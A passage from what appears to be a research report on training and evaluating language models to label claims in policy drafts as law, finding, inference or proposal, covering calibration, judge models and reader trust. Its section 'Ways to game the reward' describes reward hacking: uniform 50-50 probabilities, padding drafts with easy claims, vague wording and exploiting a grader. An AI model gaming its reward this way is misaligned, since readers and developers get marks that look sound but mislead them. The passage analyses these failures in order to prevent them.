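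A policy paper contains many claims, but these questions each had one short answer. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had already tried the idea on whole paragraphs with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They sampled many paragraphs from the model on the same subject and had another model merge them into one, with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared. If nine in ten paragraphs named the same band, for example, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence in that claim. They then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

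The next stage was reinforcement learning with a simulated reader. The reader read a paragraph the model had written and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's reward depended on the probability assigned to the right answer. The trained model was better calibrated than one rewarded for accuracy alone and at least as accurate, and tests with human readers on trivia questions confirmed this. The improvement carried over to short biographies, which the model had not been trained to write.

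Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model to give a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of its chest X-ray descriptions. Another model judged whether the radiologist's report supported the sentence, and a logarithmic rule turned that judgement into a reward. The risk of deliberate errors was small because the training signal applied only to the confidence numbers, not to the description.

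| Sentences kept | Before training: number | Before training: supported | After training: number | After training: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,131 | 42.5% | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 8 or more | 5,128 | 44.7% | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Confidence 10 | 1,379 | 44.7% | 53 | 64.2% |

Before training, a score of 10 was hardly any indication that a sentence was supported. After training it was a better one, though more than a third of the sentences scored 10 still lacked support. Calibration error fell from 0.438 to 0.239, so the scores became useful for deciding which sentences to check first, but they were still a poor reason to skip checking. The radiology reports also came with an expert's version to compare against, which a new policy paper doesn't have.

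The same experiment shows a limit of learning from examples. When the researchers instead trained the model to copy the correct confidence after each sentence, calibration error stayed at about 0.44, probably because a single sentence is either supported or not, so the examples contained only the two extremes. With one score for a whole report, copying reduced the error from 0.642 to 0.206, but reinforcement learning reached 0.106.

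*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce during training. If it always states 95%, it gets no signal that 60% would have earned a higher reward. For the same reason, a model that never labels a sentence "inference" can't be rewarded for doing so. It therefore makes sense to teach the labels by example before reinforcement learning, as Band and colleagues did with statements of confidence.

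That first step can also do harm. Damani and colleagues tried a short round of examples before their mathematics training. It gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply, possibly because the model had forgotten some of what it knew. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains confidence separately from answers and reports better calibration with similar or better accuracy in several models.

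### When one mistake is worse than the other

A model that gives a sentence a 70% chance of being a finding still has to choose a label. The most probable label isn't always the best one, because one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If the model labels a guess as a finding, a reader may act on it, whereas a reader who sees a finding labeled as a guess will probably just look it up.

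Suppose that calling an inference a finding costs c, and that the reverse mistake costs 1. Let f be the probability that the sentence is a finding. The label "finding" then has an average cost of c(1 − f), and the label "inference" has an average cost of f. "Finding" is the cheaper label only if

c(1 − f) < f, which means f > c/(1 + c)

With c = 4, the model should write "finding" only when f is above 0.8. When f is 0.7, the average penalty would be 1.2 for "finding" and 0.7 for "inference", so the model should write "inference" even though "finding" is more probable. Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic for their confidence targets, where a target of 80% means a penalty of 4 points.

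With four types of claim, a model can mislabel a claim in twelve ways. Each mistake has its own penalty, and the model should choose the label with the lowest average penalty. Calling a bill established law is among the worst mistakes, since somebody may spend money to comply with it. If its penalty is ten times that of calling a law a proposal, the model would need to be about 91% sure before choosing "law" over "proposal".

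A developer could build these penalties into the reward, but then they would be the same for every user. It seems better to train the model to state its probabilities honestly and to apply the penalties afterwards. A legal department could then set a stricter threshold than a newsletter editor without retraining the model.

The threshold works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model that assigns 85% to a claim when the correct probability is 70% will label it a "finding" even though "inference" would do less harm on average. Someone also has to choose c, and no experiment has measured how much these mistakes harm readers of policy papers. If c is very high, the rule labels nearly everything an inference, which understates the status of well-supported claims.

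### Working out the status outside the model

A program can sometimes determine a claim's status from records and give the model the result. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) tested this with news about fictional companies. A claim counted as confirmed if two independent publishers had reported it. Several outlets with unrelated names belonged to the same publisher, and the model could learn this only from an ownership register. Other claims had been retracted or competed with a better-supported one.

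They trained a small model on 2,000 such cases and tested it on 500 others. Given the raw reports and the register, the model made an unsupported assertion in 28% of the cases where one was possible. Almost all of these errors came from treating two outlets of one publisher as independent confirmation. When a program had already applied the rule and attached the status to each claim, the error rate fell to 0.1%.

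Three much larger models, with 72 to 122 billion parameters, received the rule in their instructions without any further training.

| Model | Raw reports | Claims listed with their sources | Claims with status attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.0% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.0% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 53.7% | 67.0% | 5.0% |

The table shows the rate of unsupported assertions. Converting the reports into a list of claims and sources made the large models worse, partly because they then relied on retracted claims in almost every case that involved one. The list contained the information needed to avoid this, since the small model handled retractions perfectly in the same format after training. Evidently, a model may not apply the rule for a label even when it has been told the rule.

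The same rule produced the status and defined the right answers, so the near-perfect results with status attached show that models mostly pass on a status they receive, not that two publishers are enough to confirm a story. Even with the status attached, gpt-oss-120b often answered "unknown" when it should have reported a claim as unconfirmed, so it understated the claim's status instead of overstating it.

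In policy writing, this method works best for laws and proposals, because legislatures and official journals record what stage a text has reached and a program can look that up on the day of drafting. Dates alone also help. In another experiment, Duggal and colleagues added dates to retrieved notes, and the three large models answered 17 to 25 percentage points more of the time-related questions correctly.

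But the program has to attach each record to the right claim. When Duggal and colleagues grouped notes by similarity of wording, their system identified the latest relevant note as the current version for only 23% of questions about updated facts. Statutes have numbers and sections, which should make matching easier, but when a draft refers to "the new chip rule", the program has to identify which rule that is.

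No register could say whether a sentence is a finding or an inference. Someone, or some model, has to compare it with the sources.

### Ways to game the reward

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward, including behaviour the developer didn't intend. A model that can't tell findings from inferences might give every sentence a 50% chance of being either. If half of the sentences are findings, the model is perfectly calibrated, but with c = 4 it will label every sentence "inference", so readers can't use its labels to tell which sentences are findings.

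Developers should reward the squared score rather than low calibration error. A model that always answers 50-50 scores −0.5 per sentence, while one that identifies every type correctly and with certainty scores 0, so learning to tell the types apart raises the reward. The training text also needs plenty of clear findings, and the penalty for downgrading them must stay above zero.

A drafting model can also choose which claims to make, so it can raise its score by adding easy ones. Suppose the reward is the average score over all the sentences in a draft, and the draft has ten disputed sentences that earn −0.42 each. If the model adds ten sentences such as "The AI Act is an EU regulation", each of which earns 0, the average improves to −0.21, even though the disputed sentences are no better marked and the draft is longer and duller.

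Vague claims also raise a model's accuracy score, because they count as correct. When Band and colleagues tested their models on biographies, they noticed a higher proportion of less precise statements. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model assigned 75% and 50% confidence to claims about which teams he had worked for, and used "I am certain" only for the claim that he had a profound impact on Formula 1.

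The radiology experiment avoided this by training only the confidence numbers, so the model gained nothing from changing what it wrote. A policy tool could be trained the same way. The model would write the draft first, a separate program would split it into claims, and training would apply only to the marks. The drawback is that the model learns to label overreaching conclusions but doesn't learn to stop writing them.

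Developers who also want to train the writing can decide in advance which questions a paper must answer and reward only the claims that answer them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that some rewards for factual accuracy also include terms for detail and relevance, because a model could otherwise score well by writing very little.

A model can also learn to exploit the grader. The simulated reader in Band and colleagues' experiment estimated the probability of each answer separately, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%. Without a correction, the model could have earned a high reward by writing a paragraph that made every answer look likely. The researchers added a penalty for totals other than 100%, and another to stop the model drifting too far from its starting point.

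Language models may also be poor graders of legal claims. In *LP-Eval* (2026), experts rated model-written statements of valid law higher when they came from well-established cases than when they came from recent ones. Language models that rated the same statements missed this difference, even with a scoring guide that legal experts had helped to design. If developers used such a model to grade a drafting model's claims during training, the grades would do little to teach the drafting model this difference. Lawyers would need to label at least a sample of the legal claims in each round of training.

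### The training set that nobody has built

A training set for the four claim types would pair passages from policy papers with the dated documents they draw on. Many passages should come from model-written drafts, because a model has to label its own sentences and may have worded them wrongly. Each claim would need reference labels and a record of what justifies them.

Training would also need contrasting examples that have the same wording but different correct labels. Otherwise a model could do well by learning that "will" means a forecast and "should" means a proposal.

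| Claim type | What the record contains | Contrasting example |
|---|---|---|
| Established law | Jurisdiction, date, stage and operative text | The same provision while it was still a bill |
| Empirical finding | The passage that reports the result | The same sentence after that document has been removed |
| Inference | The evidence it starts from and the missing step | The same conclusion once a cited study has tested it |
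| Proposal | Who proposes it and what stage it has reached | A forecast worded with "should", such as "prices should fall" |

Removing paragraphs, as Damani and colleagues do, would produce the contrasts for findings with little effort. For law, official records of the same text before and after enactment would provide them.

Part of the labelling can be automated. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, uses a language model to extract obligations, permissions and prohibitions from documents that agencies publish. Its instructions limit the search to text that would become law and exclude the agency's explanations, which a careless labeller might also mark as law. But the extracted provisions are proposals until the agency adopts the rule, so the label for whether a provision is proposed or adopted must come from the official record, not the extracted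 text.

The language model calls for DOCKET cost about $340 in total. Human labels would cost far more. Each claim needs at least three labellers, one of them a lawyer, and the dataset should keep every label, not just the majority's, so that the model can learn where experts disagree. If checking a claim against its sources takes ten minutes, three people would need a combined 2,500 hours to label 5,000 claims. Starting with 5,000 claims is a guess, based on the studies above, which trained on anything from 1,500 radiology reports to 20,000 questions.

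Every training example also needs a date in the model's input. In June 2026 the correct label for the AI Act's new deadline was "proposal", and a model that learned this label without the date would have been mislabeling the deadline by the end of July.

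## How can claim-type marking be tested?

A test of claim-type marking compares a system's marks with labels that experts have assigned after reading the sources. Nobody seems to have published one for the four claim types, just as nobody has built the training set, but researchers have tried most of the parts on other tasks. The test would have five steps:

1. Split the draft into single claims.
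2. Have several experts label each claim from its sources, as of a stated date.
3. Measure how far the experts agree.
4. Compare the system's marks with the experts' reference labels.
5. Count the errors by direction and weigh them by the harm they do.

Running the test in two versions makes sense. In the first, every system marks the same set of drafts, which makes the comparison fair. In the second, each system marks a draft it has written itself, which is closer to real use but gives an easier task to a system that makes only safe claims.

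### Splitting the draft

The sentence "The chip rule, which took effect on 19 November, will widen the gap" contains a claim about a law and an inference, so no single label fits it. Language models are fairly good at splitting text like this into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

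Repairing those 13 can add details that the draft left out. A tool might turn "It binds exporters" into "The chip rule has bound exporters since 19 November 2026", and the added date would let the draft pass a check it should fail. *TriQua* (2026) reports this fault in VeriScore, a splitting tool that was otherwise the best at making claims stand alone.

Splitting too little is also risky. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. Splitting too much can remove an attribution. If "The Bureau believes that the arrangements were illegal" becomes "The arrangements were illegal", the experts will label a claim the draft does not make. Someone therefore has to compare the list of claims with the draft before the labelling starts.

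### Labels that expire

Experts should use the documents to label each claim, without seeing the system's mark, and record the jurisdiction, the date and the passage that justifies the label. The date is needed because the correct label for a sentence such as "The new deadline for high-risk AI binds providers" can change over time. A label tied to a specific day, like the answers to Li and colleagues' questions about statutes in force, does not go out of date.

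Wrong or outdated labels can distort a test. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 cases in which its automatic method disagreed with the reference labels. In 28 of them, the label was wrong because an annotator had made a mistake or the answer had since changed.

For a claim about an old dispute, the expert needs the date of the events as well as the date of the draft, as in the Chinese civil cases that Huang and colleagues studied. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions on German statutes that separate two kinds of mistake. A model can apply a rule that lawmakers have since replaced, or apply a new rule to events that the old one governs. A test of policy drafts should count these mistakes separately, because searching for newer documents would help with only the first.

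### Do the experts agree?

Two experts who label at random will sometimes choose the same label. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two experts agree on 80% of claims and would agree on 28% by chance, kappa is 0.52/0.72, or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

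Low agreement may mean that the instructions are unclear, but sometimes the question itself is open. When experts compared pairs of research reports for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), any two of them agreed only 58% of the time. Using the majority's label as the single answer key hides the dispute and can change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model whose verdicts matched at least one expert in 83% of cases and the majority in 51%.

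If the test set keeps every expert's label, as the training set should, evaluators can score the system in two ways. When the experts agree on a claim, evaluators can check whether the system's mark matches their label. When the experts disagree, the system should give a probability for each label, which evaluators can compare with the share of experts who chose it.

The designers should also choose their statistic before seeing any results. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, planned to accept a model as a grader of humanitarian reports if its agreement with Kumar's own labels reached 0.7, but didn't specify how to measure agreement. All four models passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa.

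### Two systems with the same accuracy

The numbers in this example are invented. A draft contains 100 claims, and the experts have labelled 30 as law, 30 as findings, 25 as inferences and 15 as proposals. Two systems mark the claims. Each cell gives the count for System A and then for System B.

| Reference label | Marked law | Marked finding | Marked inference | Marked proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
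| Law (30) | 27 / 21 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Finding (30) | 0 / 0 | 27 / 20 | 3 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Inference (25) | 2 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 13 / 23 | 0 / 0 |
| Proposal (15) | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 9 / 12 |
| Total marks | 34 / 22 | 37 / 22 | 20 / 44 | 9 / 12 |

Both systems get 76 claims right. For A, the agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = (0.30 × 0.34) + (0.30 × 0.37) + (0.25 × 0.20) + (0.15 × 0.09) = 0.2765

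so kappa is (0.76 − 0.2765) / (1 − 0.2765), or about 0.67. For B, pₑ is 0.26 and kappa is about 0.68. Neither measure separates the systems.

A and B differ in the direction of their errors. A overstates 17 of the 40 inferences and proposals (42.5%) by marking them as law or findings, while B overstates 3 (7.5%). In the other direction, A marks 6 of the 60 laws and findings as inferences (10%), and B marks 19 (32%). A reader who trusts every "law" and "finding" mark will be wrong about 24% of those claims with A and 7% with B. But a reader who checks everything B marks as an inference will look up 44 claims, 21 of which are not inferences.

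Kappa doesn't capture this because it treats all errors alike. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which suits a scale such as "absent, partial, present", but the four claim types don't form a scale. The usual weights also give the same penalty for calling an inference a finding as for calling a finding an inference.

Suppose instead that each overstatement has a weight of c and every other error has a weight of 1, as in the threshold for choosing a label. Then A's errors total 17c + 7 and B's total 3c + 21. The totals are equal at c = 1, so B has the lower total whenever an overstatement does more harm than another error. At c = 4, A's total is 75 and B's is 33.

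A system that marked every claim as an inference would match A's weighted error total of 75 at c = 4, since it would make 75 errors and overstate nothing. Yet readers would learn nothing from its marks, and its kappa would be 0. Test results should therefore include kappa and the full table of errors alongside the weighted total, so that readers who use a different c can recalculate it.

One draft is also too little evidence, and a proper test needs many. With 40 inferences and proposals, the 95% interval for the overstatement rate runs from about 29% to 58% for A and from 3% to 20% for B. These intervals treat the claims as independent, but claims in one draft often share a source and a misreading of it, so the real uncertainty is larger.

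### Paired passages

System A might be misreading the sources, or it might be ignoring them and judging each sentence by its tone. A table of errors can't show which, but a method that Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) developed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* can. Experts make small edits to a test item that change its correct answer, and a system gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. Across ten existing datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the originals.

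For claim types, the draft sentence can stay the same while its source changes, as in the contrasting examples for training. These examples are invented too, so that a system can't answer from memory:

| Draft sentence | One source | The other source | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exporters must log the location of every advanced chip." | An act in force since 1 March | A bill in committee, with the same text | Law; proposal |
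| "The rule cut smuggling by 12%." | Customs records from before and after the rule | An impact assessment that assumes a 12% cut | Finding; inference |

The second set of edits should change the tone but keep the source the same. "Exporters must definitely log" and "Exporters may have to log" should get the same claim-type mark if they have the same source. Combining both kinds of edit gives four versions: enacted or proposed, each in an assured or a hesitant tone. A system that relies only on tone will mark 50% of the versions correctly but never all four in a set.

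Du and colleagues have published templates for such rewording. In their experiments, formal wording was among the kinds most likely to make models accept a false statement. This is a concern for policy papers, since nearly all of them are formal.

Gardner and colleagues found that one person can produce 1,000 edited items in about a week. They advise experts to write the items without checking them against a model, because the test would otherwise target that model's weaknesses. They also point out that the method can only reveal failure, because a system that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

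### When a language model does the grading

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often use a judge model instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found 66% to 96% agreement between judges and experts across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. For long literature surveys, *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.65 between the judge and experts, compared with 0.70 between experts.

Results for model judges in law are mixed. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases and got a kappa of 0.45 on its only categorical measure. That is moderate agreement by the usual convention, though the paper calls it "substantial agreement". In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to questions about statutes. Nearly all the disagreements were over answers that the humans accepted and the judge rejected (10.8%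 of all answers), while the reverse happened in 0.9%. As a result, the judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct, compared with 72.0% for the humans.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for this. Let θ be the true rate of overstatement, s the share of real overstatements that the judge catches, and f the share of sound marks that it wrongly flags. The judge will report a rate of

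r = θs + (1 − θ)f

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the judge would report 39.8% for System A, close to the true 42.5%, but 15.3% for System B, twice the true 7.5%. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

To estimate s and f, experts have to label a sample that the judge has also graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled items are enough to narrow the estimate of the true rate to a range of ten percentage points.

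The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Applying one shared correction to both models made the error worse, at 33.0 and 21.8 points. A different method with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

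The same could happen with the invented systems. If the judge caught only a quarter of A's overstatements and wrongly flagged 5% of its sound marks, A's reported rate would be 13.5%, and A would look better than B.

One reason to expect uneven errors from LLM judges is that tone can affect their verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted judges' verdicts towards it by 8 to 14 points with one prompt design and by at most 2 points with another. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that older LLM judges preferred neutral to emphatic wording, so the direction of the effect has to be measured for each judge.

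Letting the judge look at the evidence doesn't remove the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still graded the job a failure because of a false "expert" note. A judge of claim types should at least never see the system's mark. It can assign its own label from the sources, and an ordinary program can compare the two. The judge should also come from a different model family, since *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) warns that auditors from the same family may share blind spots, especially for understatement.

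### Conflicting evidence

A claim can have the right label and still mislead. "Finding" is correct for a result that one study reports, even if three others report the opposite. SmoothScore has a judge weigh a whole conclusion against the evidence on both sides, whereas Liu and colleagues' ConflictScore counts documents. A model splits an answer into claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

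- ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims in conflict.
- ConflictScore-Ratio is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that support or contradict the claim, averaged over all claims.

Suppose an answer makes two claims. Three documents support the first and one contradicts it, while the second has only supporting documents. The count score is 1/2, and the ratio score is (1/4 + 0)/2, or 0.125.

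Partial support counts as support, which rewards careful wording. For example, a document about severe allergies contradicts "everyone should get vaccinated" but supports "most people should, with exceptions for severe allergies".

The method detects conflicts well. On 2,293 test items, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 93% of the time and found 90% of the real conflicts. Liu and colleagues then had three models write 100 short reports each from contradictory documents. About half of the claims were in conflict, and instructions to hedge and attribute hardly helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's share of conflicting claims fell from 51.3% to 50.2% with the most detailed instructions, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 53.9% to 55.8%.

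Liu and colleagues suspect that the scoring is partly responsible. A model told to attribute its claims may write "A reports X" and "B reports Y", and the method then treats each statement as taking a side. This is a serious flaw for policy writing, because an honest account of a dispute needs such sentences.

The method also gives every document equal weight, which doesn't work for law. ConflictScore would report a conflict between the amended AI Act and old guides that give the previous deadline, although the law is settled. Liu and colleagues describe a similar case from Singapore, in which a model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal. After receiving the conflict signal, it changed its answer to say that chewing gum itself is illegal, because several documents stated this.

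Such reversals were rare. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the signal to correct 37 of 50 wrong answers, but changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. The score therefore seems more useful for choosing which claims an expert should check than for grading a draft.

### Automated audits of hedging

A fixed test finds only the errors its designers thought of. In an automated audit, one model instead searches for unwanted behavior in another, but a search across many topics will turn up some apparent patterns by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called DISCO. In one of the paper's tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for subjects on which GPT-4o mini makes contested claims without hedging.

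The searching model proposes a pattern and commits to a statistical test before it sees any answers. A separate call to the model writes 20 questions, GPT-4o mini answers them, and the system checks the answers for words on a list of hedges. The result is converted to an "e-value", which works like the money a gambler would have after starting with one dollar and betting that the pattern was real. Further rounds of questions multiply that amount or shrink it.

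At the end, the program decides which patterns to report while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false. In the basic procedure, if the search has tested K patterns and the limit is 10%, the program may report k of them only if each has an e-value of at least K/(0.1k). Reporting 10 patterns therefore requires e-values of at least 30 if the search tested 30 patterns, but only 15 if it tested 15. Earlier methods had to fix K in advance, usually at the maximum the budget allowed. DISCO uses the number of patterns it actually tested. To allow this, it limits the information the searching model receives between rounds.

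These are the average results per run on the hedging task. The last column is a separate statistical estimate, so it doesn't exactly match the counts.

| Method | Patterns reported | Confirmed on new questions | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o mini about its own habits | 7.5 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Searching agent without error control | 7.5 | 6.2 | 14% |
| The same agent with the basic procedure | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0% |
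| DISCO | 12.0 | 11.7 | 1% |

Asking a model whether it overstates things is evidently a poor way to find out.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes another safeguard, mixing meaningless decoy patterns into the search and then using held-out data to check any patterns that survive. In a simulation with no real patterns, the chance of a false report was 22.6% with 100 decoys and no held-out check, and 3.7% with 1,000 decoys and the check.

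The hedging audit measures wording, not epistemic status, so a model that put "may" in every sentence would pass even though settled claims need no hedge. GPT-4o mini is also an old model. But the search procedure doesn't depend on the word list, so an auditor could replace the list with a judge that experts have checked, and search for patterns such as "marks a regulator's forecast as a finding when it comes from a press release".

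### What governance drafting adds

*CALRK-Bench* (2026) observes that most legal benchmarks assume one known rule governs each question. A paper on AI policy may compare six countries, and "Developers must report serious incidents" can be law in one, a bill in another and a think tank's suggestion in a third. The test should include drafts that don't name the country, where the right response is to point out the gap instead of choosing a mark, and drafts that cite one country's statute for a claim about another. At least two lawyers from each jurisdiction would have to label the claims so that the designers can calculate kappa, a measure of agreement, for each jurisdiction.

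A test for pending bills should check whether a system updates its marks as the bills progress. The system first marks a draft as of a certain day, using only documents published by then, and marks it again after receiving later documents. For the AI Act's new deadline, the mark should change to "law" on the date the amendment entered into force, not the date Parliament voted. The training data of a model trained after July may include the outcome, so the designers should use recent bills or an invented legislature. They should include bills that lapsed without any announcement, and score the stage separately from the claim type, since marking a lapsed bill as a pending proposal is a smaller mistake than marking it as law.

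Claims by interested parties are harder to test because the source's interest may not change the claim type. If a trade association's study reports that a rule cost its members $2 billion, that is an empirical finding, just as it would be if a public auditor had reported it. The stated confidence should differ, however, and the provenance mark should name the association. A pair of passages that differ only in the source would test whether a model makes these changes.

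Small models may well fail a test of claim-type marking. Turkish verbs can take an ending that commits the speaker more firmly to a claim or one that presents it as indirect knowledge. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026), people chose the firmer ending more often when the source was trustworthy. Turkcell-LLM-7B chose it 97% of the time for trustworthy sources and 90% for untrustworthy ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and Trendyol-LLM-7B never chose it.

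The test also needs cases in which independent data confirm an interested party's claims. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by marking every company's claims as doubtful.

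## Do readers understand and use the marks?

A system can match the experts' labels perfectly and still not help readers if they overlook or misread its marks. In experiments on AI answers, marks of doubt usually made people more cautious but rarely led to better decisions. Almost all the participants were members of the public. No published study seems to have tested such marks on officials, legislators' staff or policy analysts reading an AI draft.

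### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read the answers to 40 questions, with the model's default explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the answers' reliability that the models' wording left out.

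Another 179 people read explanations written to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the model's internal confidence. Their estimates fell as the wording became less sure. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the benefit of such a model is a projection.

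Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to find a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Policy readers are better placed because they can open the regulation, but the mark needs to include what to look for.

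How much people rely on an answer also depends on the phrase that marks it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 84% of answers marked "most likely", the same as for "I am sure". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Still, marking a forecast "most likely" may not make many readers more cautious.

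First-person doubt seems to work better than impersonal doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. This finding is hard to apply to policy papers, which are usually impersonal. A specific statement such as "none of the cited sources measures the gap" is also impersonal, but it gives the reader much more information than "there is an uncertainty" and might do better in a test.

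Hedging can also make readers more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a finding that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate.

### Links and highlighting in AI search

The largest experiment is also the closest to policy writing. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime and what governments do to fight inflation. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Some participants saw plain answers, and others saw answers with reference links or coloured highlighting. Green meant a search had found similar content elsewhere,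 and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant.

| Comparison | Trust (1–7) | Willingness to share (1–7) | Seconds spent per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links instead of none | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 |
| One faulty link instead of all valid | −0.02 | −0.01 | +1.2 |
| Highlighting instead of none | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 |
| Orange only instead of orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 | −2.7 |

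People spent longer on answers with links, but they trusted an answer with a broken or irrelevant link about as much as one whose links were all valid. The effects are small, and the effects of a faulty link could easily be due to chance.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low". Their design can't establish this for high confidence, because no version had green highlighting alone. Their figures also suggest that readers reacted badly to seeing only the doubts marked. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange, the average drop of 0.16 and the difference of 0.34 between orange alone and both colours imply that trust fell by about 0.33 with orange alone and hardly at all with both.

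That reaction may have been reasonable, since there was conflicting evidence online about the orange sentences. The study measured trust in the whole answer, so it can't show whether readers doubted the right sentence. The highlighted answers also had no links, so readers couldn't go from an orange mark to the evidence behind it.

### When only some claims have labels

A label on one claim can change how people read the claims without labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false news headlines. People believed those headlines less, but they believed the false headlines without warnings more than they would have if none had carried warnings. They seem to have assumed that someone had checked the unlabelled headlines and found nothing wrong. According to *The implied truth effect*, a summary on the learning site 1Cademy, this increase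 was almost a third as large as the drop that a warning caused.

A draft that marks only some of its inferences could mislead in the same way, and could be worse than a draft with no marks. Suppose that a mark lowers belief in an overstated claim by 3 units, and that the presence of marks raises belief in every unmarked claim by 1. If a draft has 20 overstated claims and a tool marks four of them, belief in those four falls by 12 units in total, while belief in the other 16 rises by 16. The tool has to mark more than five to do more good than harm. This example borrows its ratio from headlines, and it leaves out the benefit of raising readers' belief in the sound claims.

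Pennycook and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they labelled some true headlines as verified, because a missing label no longer looked like approval. The equivalent in a policy paper would be to mark both well-supported and doubtful claims, which also fits the results for green and orange highlighting. If that is too much work, the paper should at least state which parts nobody has checked.

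### "Believes" and "knows"

Wording can also change whether readers think a question has a right answer. *Epistemic language in news headlines shapes readers' perceptions of objectivity* (Chuey, Luo and Markman, 2024) examines this effect, and an earlier version, *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers’ perceptions of objectivity*, reports six studies. People who read that "tortoise breeders believe" tortoises are becoming more popular pets rated the claim as less objective, and less likely to be true, than people who read that the breeders "know" it. The effect also appeared with headlines about climate change. *Is it a fact?* (Bownds, 2024) quotes the researchers as saying that "Scientists believe" made even record methane emissions seem more like a matter of opinion.

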